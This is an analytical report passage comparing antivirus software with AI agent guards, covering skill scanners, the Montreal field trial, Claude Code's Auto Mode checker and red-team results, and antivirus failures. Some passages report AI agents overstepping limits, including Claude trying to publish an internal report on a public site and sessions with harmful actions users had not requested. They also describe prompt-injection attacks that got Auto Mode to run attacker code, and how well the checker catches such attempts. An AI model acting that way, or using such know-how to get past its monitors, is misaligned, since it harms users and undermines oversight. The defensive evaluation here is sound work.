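Ordinary skills cause systematic false alarms too. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports critical scanner findings for 11 skills. Eight of them list a credential they need, and the library's maintainers say the scanner wrongly flags normal use of a service as theft of its access key. The maintainers have an interest in this explanation, but they accepted another finding as genuine and fixed the fault.

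Audit results can confuse users. ClawHub's *Agent Guard* (2026) audits a skill called agent-guard, which searches web pages, bug reports and messages for signs of prompt injection. In May 2026, the audit carried the label "Malicious", but the explanation below it described a defensive tool with no evidence of malicious intent and code that matched its stated purpose.

The explanation is more convincing than the label because it describes what the code does, while the label comes with no reason. One possible cause is that a program that recognises attacks has to contain patterns that resemble them.

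The audit also raised a more useful concern, with medium confidence. The skill's instructions show the agent how to send suspicious text to the guard. If the agent follows them carelessly, hostile text could run as a command before the guard has examined it. This would be a design flaw in an honest tool, and the defence itself would give attackers a way in. A user who noticed that the label was wrong might have dismissed the whole audit and missed this concern.

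### Fake antivirus and fake security skills

Fake antivirus programs were a common fraud in the 2000s. They typically displayed false warnings of infection and demanded payment to remove the supposed malware, and some installed malware of their own. The fraud worked because people wanted protection and couldn't easily tell a real scan from a fake one.

There seems to be no well-documented case yet of a malicious skill posing as a security tool, though attackers have used other false identities. *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributes 54.1% of the malicious activity it observed to a single actor who impersonated brands. But public lists of malicious skills are incomplete, so fake security skills may already exist. Snyk's report, for example, leaves out some confirmed cases because they were still active or contained sensitive information.

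The nearest documented case is a security skill described in its own code as blocking attacks and cleaning up hostile input. ClawHub's *Claw Security Suite*, an audit of the skill, found that it mostly just detects and reports attacks, and that one function returns flagged text unchanged. The audit treats this as a mismatch between description and behavior rather than fraud, but a developer who believed the description might not add a control that works.

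A fake security skill could have some advantages over fake antivirus software. It might not need to deceive a person, since false endorsements worked on the model almost half the time in SkillSec-Eval. Reading everything the agent reads would also seem normal for a security skill. Unit 42 warns that installing a skill gives it complete control over the agent's identity, although systems such as SkillGuard try to limit a skill's permissions. Attackers can also compromise a real guard package instead of making a fake one.

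Scanners may not help much against fake guards. Holzbauer and colleagues' method didn't count a project as suspicious if it classed the project as a security tool. That avoids false alarms about real guards but could also clear a fake one. Scanners without such an exception may flag both, and users who have seen real guards labelled malicious may ignore a correct warning.

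## Observations of antivirus and agent guards in everyday use

Laboratory tests leave out the user, who decides what to download, which warnings to obey and whether to keep protection switched on. In a field trial in Montreal, an antivirus product seems to have caught a smaller share of threats than in laboratory tests, though it still stopped most of them. Anthropic has published field data on Auto Mode, a guard built into its own coding agent. The data look favourable, but the main comparison is between groups of sessions that may also differ in ways other than the guard.

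### The Montreal trial

Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues modelled their study on clinical trials of medicines. From November 2011 to February 2012, 50 people used Windows 7 laptops as they normally would at home. Every laptop ran Trend Micro's OfficeScan antivirus, with daily updates and full scans. Participants bought the laptops at a reduced price and kept them after the study, so that they would treat them as their own. Once a month they brought the laptop in and answered a questionnaire, while the researchers used other diagnostic tools to look for anything OfficeScan had missed.

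OfficeScan detected 95 different threats on 19 of the laptops. The monthly inspections and one worried user found another 20 on ten laptops, so OfficeScan caught 83% of the 115 known threats.

This figure depends on what counts as a threat. Of the 20 misses, 12 were unwanted programs, seven were adware and one was a fake antivirus program. The unwanted programs and adware were toolbars and other browser add-ons that users had unknowingly installed. They changed the home page, redirected searches or displayed advertisements. If the unwanted programs are excluded, the product caught 95 of 103 threats, or 92%.

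Several months after the trial, the researchers rescanned 19 of the 20 missed programs with OfficeScan, which still flagged none of them. Perhaps Trend Micro didn't consider most of them malicious. In that case the 83% partly reflects a disagreement about what counts as malicious, though a user whose searches keep going to the wrong site may not care about the distinction.

Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues compare their results with laboratory scores of 98% and 99%, which they say are for the same product and period. But their reference list dates both laboratory reports to 2013, and one covers Windows 8, which came out after the trial ended. The laboratories may therefore have tested a different version of the product against different malware.

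The numbers are also small. If the 103 threats were independent, random variation alone would give a plausible range of about 85% to 96% for the detection rate, which is still below the laboratory scores. But one user accounted for 28 of the 95 detections, so the real uncertainty is larger. Some detections could also have been false alarms, and the inspections could have missed some infections. Both errors would make the product look better than it was.

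The participants all lived in one area, and 64% were students. The researchers managed the updates, so the laptops were probably better maintained than most home computers. Trend Micro helped fund the trial, along with Canadian public bodies. Its funding is less worrying because the trial did not make the product look better than the laboratories did.

The trial also shows why people install antivirus software. In four months, the product blocked at least one threat for 38% of the users. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues infer that about one in three new machines would have been infected without it. The trial had no unprotected group to check this estimate against. It may be too high, because some of the blocked files might never have run, and people who know they have no antivirus software may be more careful.

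Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues also cite a 2009 report by the security firm SurfRight that does include unprotected machines. Over 55 days, 107,435 people used its scanner, which found infections on 32% of the machines with protection and 46% of those without. Many of these people probably ran the scanner because they already suspected an infection, so both rates are likely higher than normal. The gap is some evidence that antivirus software helped, but the two groups may also have behaved differently.

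### Users' trust in antivirus software

Each month, the Montreal participants rated how well the product protected them, and the average was always between 7.5 and 7.8 out of 10. Users whose product had missed something gave an average of 7.07, compared with 7.81 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but the first group had only ten people, so a real loss of trust could easily have gone undetected.

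Many of these users had little reason to lose trust, because they hadn't noticed a problem. In 15 questionnaires about missed threats, seven users reported nothing strange about their computer. Successes were easier to see, and each month between 60% and 72% of participants said that a pop-up from the product reassured them that it was working. About a third wanted the product to interact with them more. Agent guards that announce every blocked action may gain trust in the same way, even if they miss many attacks.

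People who rated themselves as highly skilled with computers were more likely to encounter malware. Seven of the nine self-rated experts had at least one attack, blocked or successful, compared with 16 of the other 41 participants. The experts may have been overconfident, or may have used their computers more. File sharing was a stronger predictor. Of the 14 people who used peer-to-peer networks, 12 had an attack, compared with 11 of the other 36.

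None of this shows that antivirus software makes people take more risks, because everyone in the trial had the product and there was no group without it for comparison.

### Comparing products on millions of computers

Microsoft can observe far more computers than any trial can. In 2016, Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues, some of them Microsoft staff, presented a comparison of antivirus products on Windows machines whose owners had chosen the products themselves. The data came from Windows Defender and the Malicious Software Removal Tool, a Microsoft program that looks for common malware whichever antivirus product is installed. If the tool finds malware on a protected computer, the installed product has probably missed it. The tool therefore provides a rough common standard for comparing products, although it can find only malware that Microsoft already knows about.

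The products ranked differently depending on their users' age, gender and socio-economic status, so a single ranking would have misled some buyers.

One likely reason is that people encounter different malware. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues describe a study of three million Defender devices in 2015, in which men and younger people encountered more malware overall, while older people were more susceptible to fake security software and ransomware. Batchelder and Lalonde Lévesque also point out that infection rates vary between countries, for both protected and unprotected computers.

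Customers also choose their products, and the choice may be related to their risk. In AV-Comparatives' *Security Survey 2026* (2026), advanced users overwhelmingly preferred paid products. If such users also encounter more malware, as the experts in Montreal did, a good paid product could have more infected customers than a worse free one. These invented figures show how large the effect can be:

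| | Infected with product A | Infected with product B |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious users | 90 of 9,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Users who take risks | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | 720 of 9,000 (8.0%) |
| All users | 190 of 10,000 (1.9%) | 728 of 10,000 (7.3%) |

Product B is better for both kinds of user, but its overall infection rate is almost four times as high because most of its customers take risks. Researchers can correct for this by comparing similar users, but only if they have data on the traits that matter. Caution is one of those traits, and it is harder to record than age or country, which are fairly easy.

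The records have gaps. Batchelder (2015) used the same Microsoft sources to study upgrades to Windows 10, and warned that some machines did not run the removal tool every month and that matching machines to antivirus vendors was imperfect. Many customers also switched vendors after upgrading, so if the tool finds malware on one of their machines, it may be unclear which product failed to block it.

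### Auto Mode and approval prompts

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Auto Mode replaces most of these prompts with an automated check. It became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of protection. One scans the material the agent reads, such as web pages and files, and adds a warning if it looks like prompt injection. The other, an action checker, uses a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This makes it harder for hostile text or the agent's arguments to influence the checker. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, skip the checker.

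Anthropic introduced Auto Mode because users approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure had risen to 97% by the time Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the proposed actions were probably harmless and deserved approval, so the high rates don't prove that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex.

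A controlled study gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. At some point, each tester was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it, while Auto Mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

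Axelsson expected this pattern from people who receive too many alarms. But the testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers working on real projects might pay more attention. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it leaves out false alarms.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that automatically approved some shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, Auto Mode replaces very little human review. While Auto Mode is on, Claude Code ignores their broadest rules, which would let commands bypass the checker.

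Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, and the full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a session with 100 checked calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm does less damage here than with many guards, because the agent learns why the action was blocked and can try another way. Claude Code starts asking the user again only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

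Auto Mode's checker missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out harm that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic says Auto Mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

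Auto Mode has also prevented some accidents. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto Mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one block. Many of those blocks could have been false alarms, although Anthropic presents the figure as evidence that the guard is useful.

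### Are the two groups of sessions comparable?

In Anthropic's main field result, from May and June 2026, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions it analysed contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of Auto Mode sessions. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a 10-point scale, where 7 is roughly the deletion of rows from a live database. Manual sessions also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

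These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data, so they are not rates for everyday use. They depend on how many sessions the system flagged in each mode. Suppose 10,000 sessions ran in each mode, and six in each caused serious harm. If the system flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 Auto Mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode.

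The users also differed, because Auto Mode was not yet the default and the people using it had usually chosen it, or their company had. Someone working on a live database might have preferred to approve each action, and Anthropic still recommends doing so for high-stakes changes. If so, the manual sessions had more opportunities for serious harm. But Auto Mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption and may include more actions, so comparing the two per action might favour Auto Mode more than comparing them per session does.

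A language model graded both the harm and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Its errors would matter most if they differed between the modes. For instance, if it counted the user's approval of a prompt as a request for the action, manual approval would look safer than it was.

The gap is large enough to be encouraging, and the tester study's results are consistent with it. But the field data alone don't show that Auto Mode caused the gap. Anthropic could have learned more by changing the default on a randomly chosen date for each account, then comparing all of the accounts' sessions before and after the change.

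### Attacks on Auto Mode

Most of the harm in the field data presumably came from an agent's mistakes rather than attackers. To measure prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested with Auto Mode.

Auto Mode contributed little to this. With permission checks switched off, the attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged only 0.09%, or less than one success in 720 attempts. The models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks, so the guard had almost nothing to stop. In OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, the Auto-review mode reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, so a built-in guard can make a large difference when the model is more vulnerable.

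Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models or guards in the test. Repeating a scenario ten times adds less information than testing ten new ones. If repeats of a scenario tend to turn out alike, zero successes across 72 scenarios is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 4% on similar attacks.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the checker with artificial attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then used some of the successful attacks to improve the checker, and Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement evidently carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but someone who set out to beat the new version could probably raise the miss rate again.

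According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger later got Claude Code in Auto Mode to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts in small tests. Anthropic told him the behaviour was as designed and, in his paraphrase, called Auto Mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

The reply is consistent with Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which said that the feature reduces risk without eliminating it and recommended using it in isolated environments. It fits less well with making Auto Mode the default, because many users will now have it without having read that advice. Rehberger's tests are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they illustrate that zero successes in 720 fixed attempts doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who studies the agent.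 Nasr and colleagues found the same with separate guard models.

### What a field trial of separate guards would measure

Auto Mode's results do not apply to guards that other companies sell. Anthropic controls the agent, the model and the guard, and it can compare sessions with and without the guard. A separate vendor may see only the actions that its product checks for its own customers. The human review of ClawHub's skill scanners used real skills, but it measured whether reviewers agreed with the scanners, not whether users were harmed.

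A trial like Montreal's could fill this gap with some changes, most importantly a comparison group. Researchers could randomly assign the guard to half of the participants and leave the others with whatever protection their agent already has. Nobody would have to give up existing protection, and apart from the guard, the two groups would differ only by chance.

The researchers would also have to look for attacks the guard missed. The guard's own log can't show these, so the trial would need a separate record of every tool call, with people reviewing a sample. Some successful attacks would still be hard to find, because an agent that sends out an access key may leave only a normal-looking command, whereas malware often leaves a file. Researchers could place decoy keys on participants' machines that would raise an alert if anyone tried to use them.

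The researchers should record false alarms as well as attacks, and note what each false alarm led to, such as a short delay, an abandoned task or a user switching the guard off. They should also track how many permissions people give their agents before and after installing the guard. This would test whether people who feel protected take more risks, which the Montreal trial could not do.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than Montreal's. Suppose 5% of developers without the guard suffered a successful attack over four months, and the guard halved this to 2.5%. The trial would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, it would need about 4,700 in each group. A trial that measured agents' harmful mistakes instead could be smaller if those are more common than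 successful attacks.

Even a large trial would reveal little about attacks aimed at a single company, which the Montreal researchers also excluded. Its results could also go out of date, so researchers would need to repeat the trial if the product gained many users and therefore attracted more attackers.

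## Reported cases of antivirus software harming the machines it protects

Antivirus software has harmed computers in three main ways. Flaws in its engines have given attackers high privileges, its inspection of encrypted web traffic has weakened the encryption, and faulty updates have stopped machines from working. Faulty updates caused the largest measured harm. Attackers have used some of the engine flaws, including three in Microsoft Defender in 2026, but there seems to be no public count of the computers they broke into.

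### Why antivirus engines attract attackers

An antivirus engine meets three conditions that make a program worth attacking:

- It opens hostile files automatically. A flaw in a word processor helps an attacker only if someone opens the attacker's document, but an on-access scanner may examine the document as soon as it arrives.
- It has high privileges. Someone who takes control of the engine can do whatever the engine can, which often includes reading and changing every file on the machine.
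- The same code runs on many machines. One flaw works against all of them, so attackers can justify a lot of effort to find it.

Antivirus engines are also hard to write safely. Malware can hide in almost any kind of file, so an engine needs code to read hundreds of formats, including old and rare ones. It must also unpack compressed programs and emulate suspicious ones, and the files it handles may be deliberately malformed.

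Agent guards meet the three conditions to different degrees. A guard model reads hostile text automatically, but if it runs in an isolated process with no permissions of its own, an attacker who defeats it gains little beyond a wrong verdict. An action checker on a developer's laptop often has the developer's permissions. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian probably meets all three conditions on Windows, because it uses the sensor that the company's customers already run.

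### Engine flaws in 2014 and 2016

In 2014 Joxean Koret, a researcher at the Singapore firm Coseinc, tested about 17 antivirus engines and reported flaws in 14 of them. SecurityWeek's *Many Antivirus Engines Plagued by Vulnerabilities* describes his methods as fairly basic. He used fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs to see if it fails, and checked things such as how the products updated themselves and who could change their files.

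Koret gave several causes. Most of the engines' code was in C and C++, which let a faulty program write outside its reserved memory. The engines supported many file formats and ran with the highest privileges. Products also downloaded updates over unencrypted connections, so someone in control of the network could tamper with them. He argued that some products weakened the operating system's protections.

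The figure of 14 is one researcher's count. Some of the flaws could be exploited remotely, while others only helped an attacker who was already on the machine. Koret reported his findings to only some of the vendors, and Bitdefender said it couldn't tell whether all the flaws he attributed to it were reproducible. But Avast, Panda, ESET and Bitdefender said they had fixed problems he found, so the survey was broadly right that such flaws were common. Several other companies used Bitdefender's engine, so a flaw in that engine could affect their customers too.

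Two years later, Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, published a more detailed account of flaws in Symantec's antivirus products. Symantec used the same core engine in all of these products, including its consumer brand Norton, so the flaws affected them all.

On Windows, Symantec ran some of its file-unpacking code in the kernel, the most privileged part of the system. This was a poor choice because the code is complicated and handles files that an attacker may have written. An attacker who exploited a flaw in it could corrupt the kernel's memory. The victim did not have to open anything, because the product inspected files as they arrived. Ormandy warned that the flaws were therefore "wormable", meaning that a program could use them to spread between machines without anyone's help.

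Some other problems came from neglect. Symantec's engine contained code from open-source libraries that the company had not updated for at least seven years. Meanwhile, researchers had published dozens of vulnerabilities in those libraries, some with working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Symantec acknowledged that it had fallen behind.

US-CERT's *Symantec and Norton Security Products Contain Critical Vulnerabilities* (2016), a US government alert, lists eight vulnerabilities in 24 products for Windows, Mac and Linux. According to the alert, a remote attacker could run any program with SYSTEM privileges or their equivalent. Symantec had already released fixes, but Ormandy noted that administrators had to update some products themselves.

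US-CERT had no evidence of attacks using these flaws when it issued the alert on 5 July 2016, so the case shows only how much damage a shared, privileged engine could do. Ormandy asked network administrators to treat antivirus software as "a significant tradeoff in terms of increasing attack surface", which is the amount of code an attacker can reach, but he did not tell people to avoid it.

### Microsoft Defender in 2026

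Flaws in Microsoft Defender led to attacks in 2026. A researcher who uses the name Nightmare Eclipse published a series of exploits for Defender after a dispute with Microsoft over how it handled vulnerability reports. The researcher is a former employee of Microsoft Germany, according to *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026).

The severity scores below are out of 10, and they and the dates of the fixes come from Microsoft's advisories.

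| Flaw | What an attacker could gain | Severity | Exploit public | Fix announced | Attacks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer | SYSTEM privileges | Important, 7.8 | By 14 April | 14 April | Yes |
| RedSun | SYSTEM privileges | Important, 7.8 | By 20 April | 19 May | Yes |
| UnDefend | Interference with Defender's updates | Low, 4.0 | By 20 April | 19 May | Yes |
| RoguePlanet | SYSTEM privileges | Important, 7.8 | 9 June | 8 July | None known in July |

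Johnivan (2026) reported in *Microsoft Defender Flaws Exploited on Windows, Two Left Unpatched* that attackers were using the first three flaws by 20 April. Microsoft did not announce fixes for RedSun and UnDefend for another 29 days. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Patches Exploited UnDefend and RedSun Defender Zero-Days*, Microsoft confirmed attacks on both but gave no details. CISA told US federal agencies to install the fixes by 3 June.

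The records conflict on whether BlueHammer was exploited. Microsoft (2026) marked it as not exploited in its 14 April advisory and kept that entry in the 30 April revision. But NIST's vulnerability database shows that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 22 April. Microsoft's entry probably describes the situation on 14 April, and the revision only added background information.

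The four flaws were local, so they were less dangerous than Symantec's in one respect: an attacker first needed some way to run programs on the machine. BlueHammer, RedSun or RoguePlanet could then turn an ordinary user's permissions into SYSTEM privileges. A hijacked coding agent could provide that initial access, since coding agents often have permission to run commands as the user. On a computer with a flaw like these, restricting the agent to an ordinary account protects the rest of the machine less than its owner might expect.

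Microsoft attributes RedSun to a failure to check properly where a link between files leads before acting on the file, and puts RoguePlanet in the same category. In both cases Defender used its high privileges on behalf of someone who lacked them. This resembles the "confusable deputy" problem that Britain's NCSC describes in AI agents, although Defender's engine has no language model that could confuse instructions with data.

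UnDefend's low rating may understate its importance because Microsoft scored only its direct effect, a limited loss of service. An attacker who stops a product from updating can then use malware that the updated product would have caught. Oberheide and colleagues found that antivirus engines detected far less of the newest malware than of older samples, so being even a few weeks behind could matter.

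Microsoft fixed a more typical engine flaw the same month. Action1's *CVE-2026-41091* describes it as a memory error with a severity of 8.1 that could let an attacker run programs remotely. It was not among the flaws with confirmed attacks.

RoguePlanet proved hard to fix. Microsoft released an update on 8 July, 29 days after the exploit became public. Kovacs found no reports of attacks by then (*Microsoft Patches Defender 'RoguePlanet' Vulnerability*). In August, the researcher Nightmare Eclipse published ShieldBreak, an exploit that got around the fix, and Microsoft released another update on 3 September. Within about a week, the researcher published ShieldCrash, which was said to get around that update too, according to SecurityWeek's *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (2026).

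Ensar Seker, head of security at SOCRadar, told SecurityWeek that this pattern may call for a redesign instead of "another narrowly targeted patch". That seems plausible, because a patch that blocks only the published attack, like a signature, may miss a modified version. The claims about ShieldCrash need some caution, since SOCRadar says the published code did not demonstrate full SYSTEM-level control and that there was no confirmed use of it in attacks.

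SOCRadar also mentions FalconFlank, an alleged flaw in CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor for Windows reported by the same researcher. If the flaw is real, it matters for Falcon Guardian as well.

### Weakened web connections

Antivirus products can also reduce security without having a flaw of this kind. Most websites use HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between the browser and the site. Some products intercept this traffic to scan it for malware. The product installs its own certificate on the computer so that the browser accepts the product in place of the real site. It then decrypts and scans the traffic, and opens a separate encrypted connection to the site.

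The browser can now check only its connection to the antivirus product. If the product uses outdated encryption on the connection to the site, or fails to check that the site is genuine, the browser can't warn the user. The user therefore depends on the antivirus vendor to check connections as carefully as browser makers do.

Durumeric, Ma and colleagues measured the effect in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017). Browsers and security products set up encrypted connections in slightly different ways. The researchers could therefore detect interception when a connection that claimed to come from Firefox, for instance, did not look like one of Firefox's. They applied this method to nearly eight billion connections at three large services:

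| Connections to | Share intercepted | Share of intercepted connections that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| A group of shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare, US traffic only | 10.9% | 54% |

These figures include interception by company network equipment and malware, so antivirus software accounts for only part of the total. Durumeric and colleagues also tested security products directly and found that nearly all of those that intercepted traffic made connections less secure. Many introduced severe vulnerabilities. They did not measure how often attackers exploited these weaknesses, and the products may have improved in the almost ten years since.

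They urged antivirus vendors to reconsider intercepting traffic, partly because software on the user's own computer has other ways to see what the browser loads. Their results are also a warning for companies that plan to route all their agents' traffic through a central guard. A gateway that decrypts traffic has to protect the outgoing connections at least as well as the agent's own software would.

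### Updates that stopped machines

The worst recorded failures of antivirus software happened without an attacker. They depended on two of the same conditions, high privileges and identical code on many machines, and on automatic updates that reached those machines quickly.

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus firm McAfee released a routine signature update that mistook a core Windows file, svchost.exe, for a virus. The antivirus software removed or quarantined the file on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, then a very common version. Many of these computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. McAfee later said that it had changed its testing process, and that it had not tested this update on the affected combination of Windows and its own product.

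McAfee said the fault affected a small share of its business customers, but the Associated Press reported that about 8,000 of 25,000 computers crashed at the University of Michigan's medical school and that some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but computers that had already installed it still needed repair. Many had no network connection, so staff had to visit them one at a time.

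This was an ordinary false alarm with unusually bad consequences. Most false alarms probably inconvenience very few people, so the number of false alarms is a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. That risk depends more on whether the product can remove files that the computer needs.

CrowdStrike's failure on 19 July 2024 was much larger. The kernel driver in its Falcon sensor reads detection rules from separate data files, which CrowdStrike could update quickly without changing the driver. According to the company's analysis, one new file relied on 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. When the driver tried to read the missing input, it read memory that it should not have, and Windows crashed.

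Several checks had failed to catch the mismatch. Earlier files of the same type had accepted any value for the last input, so tests had never made the driver read it. The program that validated new files checked them as if the sensor supplied all 21 inputs. CrowdStrike then sent the file to all its customers at once. Customers could delay new versions of the sensor itself, but not these data files.

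CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. Many of those machines belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, so the damage was greater than the count suggests. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

Recovery was slow because the driver loaded early whenever the computer started, so the computer usually crashed again before it could download a correction. Staff typically had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed its recovery key. CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

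Smaller failures can leave a computer running but less protected. Windows Central's *Is Microsoft Defender crashing on your PC?* describes a faulty update that broke Defender's scans on some machines.

### Moving security products out of the kernel

Microsoft announced a private preview of a platform for running antivirus products outside the kernel in 2025, but it is unclear whether the platform had become generally available by late 2026. Microsoft had apparently not moved all of its own product, Defender, out of the kernel, since its May 2026 advisory on UnDefend still describes Defender's platform as a combination of ordinary programs and kernel drivers. A firm that leaves the kernel before its competitors may lose some of the advantages of running there that Microsoft listed in 2024, such as early loading and resistance to tampering.

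Moving antivirus software entirely out of the kernel would solve only part of the problem. It would probably have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, or at least made recovery far easier. It would not have prevented McAfee's failure, because a program outside the kernel can still delete a vital file if it has permission. It also would not by itself prevent flaws like RedSun and RoguePlanet, which Microsoft locates in its Malware Protection Engine. That engine already runs mainly outside the kernel, but with SYSTEM privileges.

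Microsoft's 2025 announcement also included quick machine recovery, which lets a computer that can't start Windows connect to Microsoft and download a fix. After a failure like CrowdStrike's, this could save staff from repairing each computer by hand, if the computers can still reach the internet.

### What vendors have improved

Antivirus vendors have responded to these failures. Avast was already paying researchers to report flaws in 2014, and told SecurityWeek that this was why Koret had reported his findings to it. ESET took less than three days to fix the problem he found. Bitdefender audited its code, fixed further bugs and changed how it built and tested its products. Even Ormandy, who was scathing about Symantec's engine, thanked the company's security team for resolving the flaws quickly.

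Automatic updates also help. Microsoft normally updates Defender's engine once a month and its malware definitions three times a day, and most users receive fixes without doing anything. Few other programs can be fixed on so many computers so quickly.

Vendors can also limit what an attacker gains from a flaw. Ormandy recommended running unpackers and emulators in a sandbox, an environment with few privileges. In 2018 Microsoft announced that Defender could run its file-analysis code this way, initially as an option users had to switch on. A sandbox is most useful against errors in reading files, such as those in Symantec's products. The engine still needs a privileged part to quarantine or delete what it finds, so a sandbox gives less protection when that part acts on the wrong file.

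CrowdStrike now releases its detection data in stages, starting with small groups of machines, and gives customers more control over when they receive it. Microsoft requires security firms in its partner programme to release updates gradually and watch for problems. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file to 1% of its machines and waited two hours, it might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

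With staged updates, the customers who receive an update last wait longer for protection against new malware. For most updates, a delay of an hour or two seems worth accepting to avoid crashing every machine. The tradeoff is harder to judge when malware is spreading quickly, or when the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. A vendor could reasonably release updates faster in those cases, but it would then be taking the greatest risk with the updates it had the least time to test.

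The vendors' strongest argument is that their products stop a lot of malware. Microsoft counts five billion blocked threats a month. Many of those would never have done any harm, but the Montreal field trial also suggested a substantial benefit.

### Why counts of flaws don't show net harm

These cases don't show whether antivirus software does more harm than good, and a longer list of flaws wouldn't either, because the number of known flaws depends partly on how hard people look. A vendor that pays for reports may have more published flaws than one whose product nobody examines, even if its product is safer. Defender's run of reported flaws in 2026 was due in large part to one determined researcher, who may have known Microsoft's software well.

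Counting known flaws also gives them equal weight, though their effects differ greatly. The Symantec flaws affected 24 products and could have let a worm spread, but US-CERT knew of no attacks that used them. Attackers did use UnDefend, which had a much lower severity score.

The harm also has to be compared with the infections the product prevents. Suppose a product runs on a million computers and each year prevents an infection on 5% of them. If each infection would have cost $500, the benefit is $25 million a year. Once every ten years, attackers use a flaw in the product to break into 10% of the computers, at a cost of $2,000 each. That costs $200 million each time, or $20 million a year on average, so the product does slightly more good than harm. If it prevented infections on only 3% of the computers, the benefit would fall to $15 million a year, and the product would do more harm than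 good with the same number of flaws.

All of these figures are invented, and nobody seems to have good estimates of the real ones. Averages can also hide the fact that the benefits arrive steadily and are spread across many users, while the harm may come all at once. Even if the total cost is the same, a hospital can usually cope more easily with a few infected computers each month than with losing every computer on the same morning.

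Microsoft says that computers with Defender disabled were not vulnerable to Defender's 2026 flaws, but disabling it without a replacement would also have removed its protection. Installing another firm's product replaces Defender's flaws with that firm's. For most Windows users, the useful comparison is therefore between Defender and another product. A paid product has to prevent enough additional infections to justify any extra risk from its own code and updates, and neither detection scores nor lists of vulnerabilities measure whether it does.

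## Reported attacks on guard libraries, scanners and reviewing agents

Attackers can use a guard to harm its owner by tampering with the copy that people download, by exploiting a flaw in its code, or by writing text that causes its model to do harm. During 2026, criminals published malicious versions of a guard library and two related tools. Attackers also tried to exploit a flaw in a tool for testing guards. The main evidence for the third method is a laboratory demonstration in which coding agents ran hostile software they were supposed to review.

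### The malicious guardrails-ai release

Guardrails AI is a free Python library that adds safety checks to applications built on language models. Developers usually install it from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, under the name guardrails-ai.

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the Guardrails AI package on PyPI. According to Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, the attacker had stolen an employee's GitHub access token and used it to obtain the credentials for publishing a release. The malicious version added about 15 lines of code that ran whenever a program on a Linux machine loaded the library.

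Security researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined it. The maintainers' advisory, listed in the public vulnerability database OSV as *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. The maintainers saw no requests from the malicious version to their infrastructure and found no evidence that anyone had taken user data through their systems.

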